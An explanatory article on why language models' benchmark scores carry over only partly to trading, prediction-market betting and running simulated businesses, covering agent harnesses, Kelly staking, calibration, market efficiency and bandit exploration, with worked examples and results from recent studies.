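# Why language-model capability does not carry over directly to decisions in noisy, changing environments

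## Benchmark tasks and decisions in a changing environment

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The strongest models now work through long problems before answering, and they score near the top of tests in mathematics, coding and abstract reasoning. People have also begun to use them to manage money by deciding which bets to place, which shares to hold and what price to charge. The models' skill at the tests has only partly carried over to these decisions.

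According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran fifteen businesses with real money, and all fifteen lost money.

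Some of the skill transfers. GPT-6 Astra also leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending-machine business, with an average closing balance of $15,514.70. OpenAI quotes John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, who saw "a clear step forward in trading intuition evaluations" over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. His remark is weak evidence on its own, because it is a customer's comment in a product launch and includes no figures.

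### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools towards a goal, with each action affecting what comes next. The model only takes input and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including supplying the model's tools, memory and instructions.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days, with 34 tools and a business database of 19 tables. In such a test, the harness typically starts by giving the model its goal, a description of the tools and the latest information about the company. The model writes out its reasoning, perhaps including that cancellations have risen since the last price increase. It then writes a tool call, which is structured text or code that might query the database or set a new price. The harness runs the call and adds the result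 to the model's input, which the model uses to choose its next action.

The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, so whatever the agent learns has to be stored in that growing input, called the context, or in notes and files that the harness keeps. The context has a size limit, so someone has to choose what to drop. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the benchmark's harness discarded the oldest messages, including the agent's early observations, once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses old material.

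Choices like these can change a score substantially. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the second type of harness. The 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement is therefore a result of the model and harness together, as is any profit or loss an agent makes.

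### Sequential decisions under partial observation

Decision theorists have a standard description of the problem such an agent faces. In the version that Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, use, time runs in periods t = 1, 2, … up to a horizon T. In each period the agent receives an observation Xₜ and chooses an action aₜ, and a reward rₜ follows. The history before the agent's choice is everything it has seen and done so far:

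Hₜ = (X₁, a₁, r₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, Xₜ)

A policy π assigns a probability to each action for every possible history. Its performance is the expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent must find the policy with the highest J. For a language-model agent, the context holds whatever part of the history Hₜ has been kept, and the model and harness together act as the policy.

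Observation is partial when Xₜ gives only indirect evidence of the true state of the world. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has ten energy levels. Working earns a reward proportional to the current level and tends to drain it, while charging carries a small penalty and tends to restore it. In the partially observed version, the agent sees the correct level with probability q and otherwise sees one of the nine wrong levels, each equally likely. The best policy keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible level, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reading. With q = 0.8 and no prior information, a reading of 7 means an 80% chance that the level is 7, and the agent should act on that probability rather than treat the reading as certain.

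Trading fits the same description. The observations are prices and news, the action is an order, and the reward is the change in the account's value. The hidden state includes what other traders know and intend. Zhang and colleagues also study a harder version in which the agent has several candidate models of the world and does not know which is right. This version is even closer to trading, because traders do not know the true probabilities either.

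### How trading differs from a test

The formal description of a sequential decision problem covers easy problems as well as hard ones. A mathematics question, for example, is a sequential decision problem with a single step. Such benchmark tasks differ from decisions in a changing environment in five properties, and ARC-AGI-3 falls somewhere in between on these.

| Property | A FrontierMath problem | An ARC-AGI-3 game | Trading or running a business |
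|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The answer is right or wrong | The level is complete or it is not | Profit mixes skill with chance |
| Rules | Fixed | Fixed, with new mechanics at later levels | Change without notice |
| Consequences | Each problem stands alone | Last through an attempt, but the agent can reset | Lost money stays lost |
| Feedback | A grader can check at once | The next frame follows each action | Often late and indirect |
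| Opponents | None | None that learn | Competitors who adapt |

Noise makes results an unreliable sign of whether a decision was good. A bet at even odds with a 55% chance of winning is a good one, but it loses 45% of the time. A series of ten such bets loses money about a quarter of the time. An agent that judges its method by the last ten results will often abandon a sound method or keep a bad one after a run of luck.

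Noise may also affect what models learn before they are deployed. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and the field provides an exact measure of correctness. Code and mathematics provide such a measure. A market provides a profit figure, which measures the financial result exactly but is only a rough guide to the quality of the reasoning behind it. The Foundation infers its two conditions from the pattern of past progress, not from an experiment, and it wrote when the best models scored below 1% on its new games. Models have since succeeded at those games, but this does not test the second condition because the games give exact feedback.

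Every additional observation helps an agent while the rules of its environment stay fixed, but once the rules change, old observations can mislead it, and it has to decide how much of its experience to disregard. Chen and colleagues built such changes into their simulated company, where customer preferences drift, the economy moves in cycles, and competitors periodically raise the quality that customers expect. The agent can't see these shifts directly and has to infer them from cancellations, revenue and posts on a simulated social network.

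When results accumulate, a mistake can affect every later decision. On a test of 100 independent questions, a wrong answer loses only one point. An agent that stakes its whole bankroll on the third of 100 bets and loses can't place the remaining 97, however well it would have judged them. Smaller losses compound too, since an account that has fallen by 50% needs a gain of 100% to recover.

Delayed effects make causes hard to trace. In CEO-Bench, research takes days or weeks to improve the product, and a mistake may not show until customers leave or the company's reputation falls. If sales drop on day 90, the cause might be a price set on day 60 or a rival's move on day 80, and the agent has to choose a remedy before it can know which.

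Finally, competitors respond to what works. An underpriced share becomes harder to profit from as traders notice it, because their buying corrects the price, whereas a mathematics problem gets no harder when many people can solve it. CEO-Bench has a mild form of this effect. Broad product improvements help rivals catch up faster, while improvements aimed at particular customer groups are harder to copy.

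### What ARC-AGI-3 holds fixed

ARC-AGI-3 helps to separate these properties because an agent must act, observe and act again, as it would in a market. Each game presents a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and at most seven actions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. To penalise wasted actions, the Foundation divides a human baseline's number of actions for each completed level by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1% for that level. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% thus means that it learned the games about as efficiently as people do. In March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard scored 0.50%.

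ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic. The state changes only when the agent acts, and the ARC Prize Foundation replays recorded wins and losses to confirm that each game reproduces them. The instructions printed in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) state that every attempt starts from the same state and that the same actions give the same results. In the formalism of *Tycho* (2026), a complete state and a legal action determine exactly one next state. The agent may not see the whole state, though. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a level where fog hides everything outside the agent's surroundings. The games can therefore involve partial observation, as well as long plans, but they have no random outcomes or drifting rules.

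Determinism makes learning much easier, since one contradiction is enough to discard a theory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness on this principle. The model writes its theory of the game as a program. The harness runs the program against the entire recorded history and lists every mismatch, and during play it halts a plan at the first prediction that fails. With Claude Fable 5 as the model, this raised the score on the 25 public games from 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2%. (The public games are easier than the private ones on which the Foundation bases its official scores.)

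The method stops working in that form when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a bettor wants to know whether a strategy wins 55% of even-money bets or only 50%. A single loss rules out neither rate. If the bettor starts out considering both equally likely, it takes around 600 results, on average, before the evidence favours the right answer by 20 to 1. If the true rate shifts after 300 bets, the bettor never gets 600 results at the original rate.

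Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5 on CEO-Bench, which allows a rough comparison. In its best run, it finished with more than the $1 million it started with, but every model tested, including Fable 5, did worse than a rule-based program that used no language model. The two studies used different harnesses (the software around the model), and Zeng and colleagues did not try theirs on CEO-Bench, so the harness may explain part of the contrast. Still, these models handle unfamiliar interactive games well, so difficulty with interaction itself does not seem to explain their CEO-Bench results.

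Long chains of consequences can cause an agent to fail even in an environment without noise. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of online business in which the same sequence of actions always produces the same result. The best of its 18 models finished with 1,264 times the assets of the worst, and ten of the 90 runs ended in insolvency, including six by proprietary models.

### Measuring a run

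The percentage of correct answers is of little use for scoring a year of trading, so researchers use other measures from decision theory and finance.

A regime is a period during which the environment's probabilities or rules stay roughly the same. An environment that changes regimes is non-stationary. For example, if advertising channel A earns a shop $10 a day for 50 days and $2 a day for the next 50, while channel B earns $4 a day and then $7, a new regime begins on day 51.

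Regret is how much less reward an agent receives than the best available policy would. If the shop must choose one channel and keep it, A earns $600 and B $550, so an agent that picks B has a regret of $50 and an agent that picks A has none. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best action at each moment. Switching from A to B on day 51 would have earned $850, so the agent that stayed with A has a dynamic regret of $250. In a changing environment, an agent can therefore have no regret against the best fixed choice and still miss every change. Zhang and colleagues report a related measure, the optimality gap, which divides the shortfall by the best achievable reward. For the shop that stayed with A, the gap would be 29% against the switching policy. In the fully observed version of their energy task, a pretrained model working from examples had a gap of 15.9% over five steps and 43.2%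 over fifteen. Fine-tuning, or further training on solved cases, reduced the fifteen-step gap to 15%.

Investors also care about how much returns vary. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the variability of returns (their standard deviation). If safe government bonds pay 4%, a portfolio that returns 10% a year with a standard deviation of 12% has a Sharpe ratio of (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. A portfolio with the same return and twice the standard deviation has a ratio of 0.25.

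Drawdown is the fall in value from a peak to the following low. An account that grows from $10,000 to $12,000 and then falls to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25%, although it ends only 10% below where it began. E-Commerce Bench uses the largest drawdown, as a share of peak assets, to judge how close an agent came to trouble before reaching its final balance.

Buy-and-hold, the strategy of buying at the start and doing nothing until the end, is the usual baseline for a trading agent because it requires no skill. If a share index rises 12% over a year and an agent trading the same shares makes 9%, the agent has made a profit, but its decisions have earned its owner three percentage points less than buy-and-hold would have.

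These measures score the whole run, so a poor score does not show which part of the work failed. An agent that bets on football must first forecast, for instance giving the home side a 55% chance when the odds imply 50%. It must commit, staking enough to profit from the difference but not so much that a short losing streak ruins it. It must learn from the results whether its forecasts are better than the odds. It must adapt when injuries or a new manager make last season's matches a poor guide. And every week it must execute all of this through its tools, including placing the bets it decided on. Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another, so an agent that forecasts very well will still go broke if it stakes everything on every match.

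## From a good forecast to a profitable decision

### How well models forecast

Language models now forecast real events about as accurately as skilled human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus tests this in FutureEval, a tournament in which bots (programs that use language models to research and answer questions) face ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

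For a question with a fixed set of answers, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave the correct answer divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A deficit of 20 points means that where the professionals gave the correct answer 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. A difference of 0.26 points means the two probabilities are almost the same. The near-tie depends on picking good bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

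The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a long record of unusual accuracy. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (one-sided p = 0.41). On questions drawn from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to account for the time since. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this measures improving systems against a fixed baseline. Good Judgment has a stake in the question because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. FutureEval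 avoids this weakness by comparing AI systems with human forecasts from the same season.

Specialised systems get the best results. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with a company that builds one of these bots. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

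These contests measure accuracy, not earnings. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) measured both in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. They gave 23 models the same news and prices for 1,367 events on Kalshi, an American exchange that sells contracts paying $1 if a stated event happens. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They then simulated betting $1 on every market, choosing the side that looked like better value given the model's forecast.

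Of the five highlighted models, GPT-5 had the best Brier score, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the market price, but it returned only 94.3 cents per dollar bet. Grok-4 came second on accuracy but fourth on return, with 86.4 cents. The same betting rule applied to the market's own probabilities returned 89.9 cents. The uncertainty in each return is at least four cents, so the ranking by return is tentative, but the most accurate of these models did not make a profit by betting on everything.

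### Why accuracy is not profit

A bettor earns money from the difference between the true probability and the price. Suppose an agent pays 95 cents each for $1 contracts on favourites that win 90% of the time. It will usually be right, but it will lose an average of 5 cents per contract. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which further training made an agent's predictions more accurate but its trading returns worse. The most accurate version lost 14.8%.

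A poor forecast can also make money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan et al., 2026) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 60%, a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents, and a forecaster puts the probability at 90%. The forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the market price by only 10. But each contract is worth 60 cents on average, so a fixed stake of $1 earns an average profit of 20 cents.

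Whether this forecaster makes money depends on the size of the bets. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the relation in 1956. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a simulated season of football betting, uses it to define its task. Suppose the contracts on an event's possible outcomes have prices q(x) that add up to $1. An agent believes outcome x has probability p(x) and divides its whole bankroll W among the contracts in proportion to these probabilities. It spends p(x)W on outcome x, which buys p(x)W/q(x) contracts. If x happens, each of those contracts pays $1, so the agent's bankroll becomes W × p(x)/q(x).

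Each bet multiplies the bankroll, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average change in log wealth describes what happens over many bets. If the true probabilities are p*(x), that average is

g = Σ p*(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

Now write p(x)/q(x) as p*(x)/q(x) divided by p*(x)/p(x). The sum splits in two:

g = Σ p*(x) ln[p*(x)/q(x)] − Σ p*(x) ln[p*(x)/p(x)] = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The agent's growth rate is therefore the market's error minus the agent's. If the agent copies the market, g = 0 however accurate the market is. The highest growth rate that any division of the bankroll can reach is D(p*‖q), which an agent achieves if it knows the true probabilities.

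For the forecaster who believed 90%, the market's error is 0.020 and the forecaster's is 0.311, so g = 0.020 − 0.311 = −0.291. After ten such bets, a typical bankroll is about 5% of its starting size, although the same forecasts earned money at a fixed $1 a bet. The formula also converts FutureEval's points into money. If the professionals had set the odds and the bots had divided their bankroll by this rule, the bots would have lost about 18% of their money per question with a deficit of 20 points, and about a quarter of one percent with a deficit of 0.26 points.

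Whether a forecaster is closer to the truth than the market depends on how distance is measured. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices imply 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster believes 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score than the market, yet a bettor who divides a bankroll across the outcomes in proportion to these beliefs loses 28% of it on average. The forecaster does worse than the market on the divergence D, which penalises a near-zero probability for a likely outcome much more heavily than the Brier score does.

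Their remedy is to match the bet to the score. A forecaster who beats the market on the Brier score should buy or sell contracts on each outcome in proportion to the gap p(x) − q(x). In the three-outcome example, this turns the average loss into an average profit. Gu and colleagues prove that such a strategy has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster has a better expected score than the market and the market is liquid enough that the forecaster's own trades barely move the price. The proof does not bound the size of drawdowns, and it does not apply to a forecaster who has no advantage over the market price.

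### Margins, fees and waiting time

The growth formula assumes prices that add up to exactly $1, and real prices rarely do. On a fair coin, a bookmaker with no margin would offer decimal odds of 2.00, so a winning $1 bet returns $2. Odds of 1.90 on each side imply a probability of 1/1.90, or 52.6%, for heads and the same for tails. These add up to 105.3%, and the extra 5.3% is the bookmaker's margin. At those odds, a bettor has to win 52.6% of the time to break even.

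Grady and colleagues use football odds with a margin of about this size. An agent that divided its whole bankroll among the outcomes at those odds would lose a further ln(1.053), or about 0.052, from g on every bet. It can avoid most of this loss by betting only where it thinks the odds are too generous and keeping the rest of its bankroll in cash.

Exchanges charge fees instead. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test of trading agents on past Kalshi markets, gives the fee for accepting an existing offer as 7% × price × (1 − price). At 50 cents that is 1.75 cents a contract, so a buyer needs a true probability above 51.75% to profit on average. Posting an offer costs a quarter as much, though no one may accept it. The buyer also loses the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices.

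A bettor's edge is the amount by which the true probability of winning a bet exceeds the probability the price implies, after these costs. The value of an edge also depends on how long the bet ties up money, because money that is freed sooner can be bet again. Wang and colleagues' trading system ranks bets by expected return per 30 days, so an expected gain of 4% in three days counts for twelve times as much as one of 20% in six months.

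### How much to stake

Kelly staking means betting the fraction of wealth that maximises expected logarithmic growth. Take a single bet that wins with probability p and pays r dollars of profit per dollar staked, so that decimal odds of 2.10 give r = 1.10. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its bankroll multiplies it by 1 + rf if it wins and by 1 − f if it loses. Its expected log growth is

G(f) = p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

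Growth is highest where the slope is zero:

pr/(1 + rf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in f gives

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r

The numerator is the expected profit per dollar staked. If it is zero or negative, the agent should not bet. Staking more than f raises risk and lowers growth, and at roughly twice f growth falls to zero even though every bet is favourable.

All of this takes p as known, and an agent has only an estimate. Suppose it believes the home side has a 55% chance at odds of 2.10, while the true chance is 47%. The Kelly formula gives (1.10 × 0.55 − 0.45)/1.10, a stake of 14.1%. The agent expects to gain 0.0109 in log wealth per bet, which would nearly triple its money over 100 similar bets. Its actual growth rate is

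0.47 ln(1.155) + 0.53 ln(0.859) = −0.0128

After 100 bets, typical wealth is e^(−1.28), or about 28% of the starting bankroll. Many bettors therefore use fractional Kelly, betting a fixed fraction of the full Kelly stake. The table shows typical wealth after 100 such bets, as a percentage of the starting bankroll.

| Stake | If the true chance is 55% | If the true chance is 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly (14.1%) | 298% | 28% |
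| Half Kelly (7.0%) | 227% | 69% |
| Quarter Kelly (3.5%) | 161% | 89% |
| 0.1% of bankroll | 101.6% | 99.9% |

The bet itself is only slightly bad. At odds of 2.10, it breaks even with a 47.6% chance of winning. The true chance is 47%, so the agent loses an average of 1.3 cents per dollar staked, or $1.30 over one hundred fixed $1 bets. Most of the damage comes from the size of the stake. A win adds 15.5% to the bankroll and a loss removes 14.1%, so one of each leaves the agent 0.8% poorer, and it loses slightly more often than it wins.

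The mistake would also be hard to notice on a forecasting leaderboard. An error of eight percentage points adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the expected Brier score, slightly more than the 0.005 difference between GPT-5 and Grok-4 in the results of Yang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues replayed the archived decisions of Raven-Agent, their system for trading on the prediction exchange Polymarket, keeping the forecasts fixed and changing only the staking. A fixed $10 stake on each of 58 bets lost 10.7% of the money staked. Spreading the same total in proportion to each bet's apparent edge (the gap between the agent's probability and the price) lost 55.5%. The system's full set of rules, which rejected 16 of the bets and staked a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly formula on each of the rest, gained 15.9%.

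The 55.5% loss fits the worked example, because the bets that looked best to the agent included its worst mistakes. The gain of $131 on 42 trades is much weaker evidence. Some of the trades were valued at current prices because the events had not resolved. The forecasts behind the 42 trades had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than always answering 50%, so luck may well account for the profit.

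### Are the prices simply too good?

Profit depends on having information that market prices don't reflect. In what economists call an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information, so even a perfect forecaster would earn nothing. An agent's failure to profit may therefore be due more to the quality of the prices than to any weakness in the agent.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that no market can be perfectly efficient. Gathering information costs money, and if prices already reflected all of it, traders could not recover that cost and would stop gathering it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to cover the cost of gathering information. An agent can profit from these errors, but only if it finds or analyses information more cheaply than existing traders. A model that reads the same public news and statistics as everyone else has no obvious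 cost advantage.

Recent evidence mostly supports the objection for heavily traded markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that no poll-based election model would have profited by trading against Kalshi in any group of presidential contests. But exchanges priced some of the same events differently, so at least one price for each of those events was wrong. A trader who believed Polymarket's prices would have made 73 cents per dollar against Kalshi on the national presidential contracts but lost money on the governors' races. These are too few elections to show which exchange is better.

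*Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an agent can improve on the Brier score of a busy Polymarket market by at most about 0.01 to 0.03. This estimate is based on the argument that such prices are already almost calibrated, not on agents' results. In money terms 0.01 is a lot, because even an agent that knew the true probabilities could gain that much only if prices were typically about ten percentage points off. GPT-5's advantage over Kalshi was 0.003, well within the margin of error.

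KellyBench uses English football, one of the most efficient betting markets in the world. All five models that Grady and colleagues tested had a higher log loss than the market on the bets they placed. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the gap estimates −g before the bookmaker's margin. The gap ran from 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.080 for Kimi K2.5. Since none of the models forecast these matches better than the odds did, the objection is right that none would make a steady profit.

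Efficient prices can't explain the size of the losses, however, because an agent without an edge can bet almost nothing. Grady and colleagues required at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays and allowed bets of a penny. An agent that lost a penny on every matchday would have lost £1.20 of its initial £220, or about 0.5%. The models' average losses ranged from 7.9% to 89.6%, and three of the five lost their whole bankroll in at least one run.

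How far this reply holds depends on the kind of loss. Ruin, the loss of the whole bankroll, is always a failure of staking. An agent that never risks more than, for example, half its money at once can't reach zero in any finite number of bets, whatever the odds and however bad its forecasts (leaving aside minimum bets). It can still suffer smaller losses. At a 5.3% margin, an agent with no skill loses about 5% of whatever it stakes. If it stakes a tenth of its bankroll on each of 120 matchdays, it finishes with about 55% of its money on average. Accurate prices and the margin explain why those bets lose money on average, but the agent's mistake is to keep making them.

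Grady and colleagues asked for the greatest possible long-run growth, but that instruction does not justify an agent's losing this way. Without an edge, the best growth available is almost zero, so an agent that has judged its edge correctly follows the instruction by staking pennies all season, even if it might seem to be refusing the task.

### Calibration and abstention

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Bettors need calibration because the Kelly formula calculates the stake from the forecast probability. Picking the more likely winner is not enough. If an outcome has a true probability of 60%, a forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% pick the same winner, but the second would bet their whole bankroll under full Kelly.

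Good calibration on average doesn't protect a bettor from losses. Yang and colleagues measured the gap between each model's probabilities and how often the events happened. GPT-5's average gap was 4.2 percentage points, against 6.9 for the market, but GPT-5 still lost money. A four-point gap is small for most uses of a forecast, but it is more than twice Kalshi's fee on a 50-cent contract and as large as many of the edges traders look for.

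Choosing bets makes the problem worse. Suppose the market price is exactly right at 50% for each of 100 matches, and an agent estimates 55% for a random half of them and 45% for the rest. Its estimates average 50%, which is correct, but it sees a five-point edge on one side or the other of every match when there is none. A bettor needs its estimates to be calibrated when they differ from the price. For example, when it estimates 55% and the market price is 48%, the event should happen about 55% of the time.

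Experienced bettors deal with this by giving the price some weight. Grady and colleagues recount that Bill Benter, who ran a computer-based horse-racing operation in Hong Kong, combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, and staked a fraction of the Kelly amount. For a single bet, these two precautions have the same effect on the stake. In the worked example, an agent that gives a quarter of the weight to its own estimate of 55% and three quarters to the break-even price of 47.6% gets 49.5%. The full Kelly stake at 49.5% is 3.5% of the bankroll, the same as the quarter-Kelly stake at 55%. An agent that bets full Kelly on its own estimate therefore gives the price no weight as evidence.

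Declining to bet is the extreme case, in which the agent's own estimate gets no weight. Wang and colleagues first restricted the agent to bets where its apparent edge met a threshold of five percentage points, but the loss shrank only from 10.7% to 9.3%. Such a rule removes small disagreements with the market and keeps the large ones, which include the agent's worst errors. They then added checks that rejected bets when market data were out of date, the model's confidence was low, trading volume was too low or too much money was already staked on one event. At a fixed $10 stake, the loss fell to 4.7%. The sample is too small to establish how much each check helps, but most of them rely on evidence other than the size of the disagreement.

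Tests may prepare models poorly for declining to bet. On many tests a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one, so guessing carries no penalty, but a bet without an edge loses the margin on average. Models can still learn to hold back. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it could not beat the market and cut its stakes to pennies for the rest of the season. To reach that conclusion before losing much money, an agent has to record its own probabilities alongside the market's and check which were closer to the outcomes.

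## Learning from noisy feedback

To find out whether its forecasts beat the odds, an agent has to learn from results that are partly luck. A shop testing several prices to see which earns the most has the same difficulty. Researchers study the simplest case of such learning with the multi-armed bandit problem.

### The multi-armed bandit

The name "multi-armed bandit" refers to a casino slot machine with more than one arm, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. Each arm pays out with its own probability, which the player doesn't know. In each round, the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The player tries to collect as much as possible over a fixed number of rounds, and must therefore choose each time between exploiting the arm that has paid best so far and exploring one that might pay better. Regret is measured against the best policy, which is to pull the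 best arm every time.

In the basic bandit problem, the probabilities never change, there are no opponents, and one pull has no effect on the next, so the only difficulties are noise and the need to explore. Pricing resembles a bandit more closely than betting does, because a shop that charges $10 never finds out how much it would have sold at $12. A bettor can see the result of a match without betting on it, and so can test forecasts without staking money.

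### Greedy learning and upper confidence bounds

A greedy learner pulls every arm once, then always pulls the arm with the best average. Suppose arm A pays $1 60% of the time and arm B pays $1 40% of the time. If A pays nothing on its first pull and B pays $1, A's average is zero. B's average may fall, but it can never reach zero, so the learner never pulls A again. This happens in 16% of games (0.4 × 0.4) and costs the learner an average of 20 cents a round for the rest of the game.

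Bad luck does more lasting harm here than good luck, because the learner stops pulling an arm that looks worse than it is and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If an arm looks better than it is, the learner keeps pulling it, and its average reward falls towards the true value.

The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. In the form that *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives, an arm's score after t rounds is

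average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. Calculate each arm's score.
3. Pull the arm with the highest score, update its average and count, and return to step 2.

An arm's bonus shrinks when the arm is pulled and slowly grows when it isn't pulled. The table starts from the same unlucky first pulls. B then pays nothing in round 3 and $1 in round 4.

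| Rounds played | Score of A | Score of B | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | B |
| 3 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.55 | B |
| 4 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 | A |

After four rounds, B has given a reward in two of three pulls and A has given none in its only pull. The algorithm still goes back to A, because a single loss is weak evidence. Even if B had given a reward every time, the algorithm would have returned to A in round 7.

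UCB's total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the slowest growth any algorithm can achieve in the long run. A greedy learner's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because in some games it gets stuck on the wrong arm. The other standard method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payoff, draws a random value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

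### Long histories

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this problem. Their harder version had five arms, of which one gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt described the game and listed all earlier rounds. They also ran GPT-4 20 times with the simplest prompt, for 500 rounds each time. In more than 60% of those runs, it chose the best arm only a few times and then stopped choosing it.

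The only combination that explored well on this problem was GPT-4 with a prompt that included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each arm's count and average payoff in place of the list of rounds. To isolate the effect of the summary, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without it, 40 times each for 200 rounds. In 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw list, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of the game. These percentages amount to about one run and five runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. UCB failed in this way in 2% of runs and a greedy learner in 47%.

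The summary spared GPT-4 the arithmetic but did not by itself improve its choices. With the summary but no hint to explore and no chance to reason before choosing, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like the greedy learner. It chose the arm with the highest average in 99% of rounds and abandoned the best arm in six of ten runs.

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) built BanditBench, a larger test with 16 bandit problems of 5 or 20 arms. They scored each method by how often it earned significantly more than the other methods. Replacing the raw history with a summary raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 45.5% to 60.0% but lowered the much smaller Gemma 9B's score from 10.5% to 5.3%. UCB scored 90.6%.

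Part of the difference is that the models barely improved with experience. On problems where each pull either gave a reward or didn't, Gemini 1.5 Flash with the summary had chosen the best arm in 9.3% of rounds by round 100 and 10.7% by round 1,000. UCB's rate rose from 32.7% to 65.0% over the same period.

### Copying and greed

A model may also repeat an action because it appears often in the model's context. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) isolated this tendency by writing artificial histories for a ten-armed bandit in which one arm appeared up to 100 extra times, regardless of its rewards. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, while the largest, with 27 billion, did so 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning reduced the tendency in the smallest model. Schmied and colleagues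 suggest that it comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue the patterns in a text.

The larger models were greedy instead. Over 50 rounds with ten arms, the 9-billion and 27-billion versions tried an average of 6.5 arms and rarely tried a new one after round 10. Without step-by-step reasoning, every version tried only about a quarter of the arms. When the experimenters made the agent try every arm once at the start, the largest version performed nearly as well as UCB. It could choose well among arms once it had evidence on all of them, so its main weakness was collecting that evidence. Trying each arm once is not always enough, though, as the greedy learner in the example above shows.

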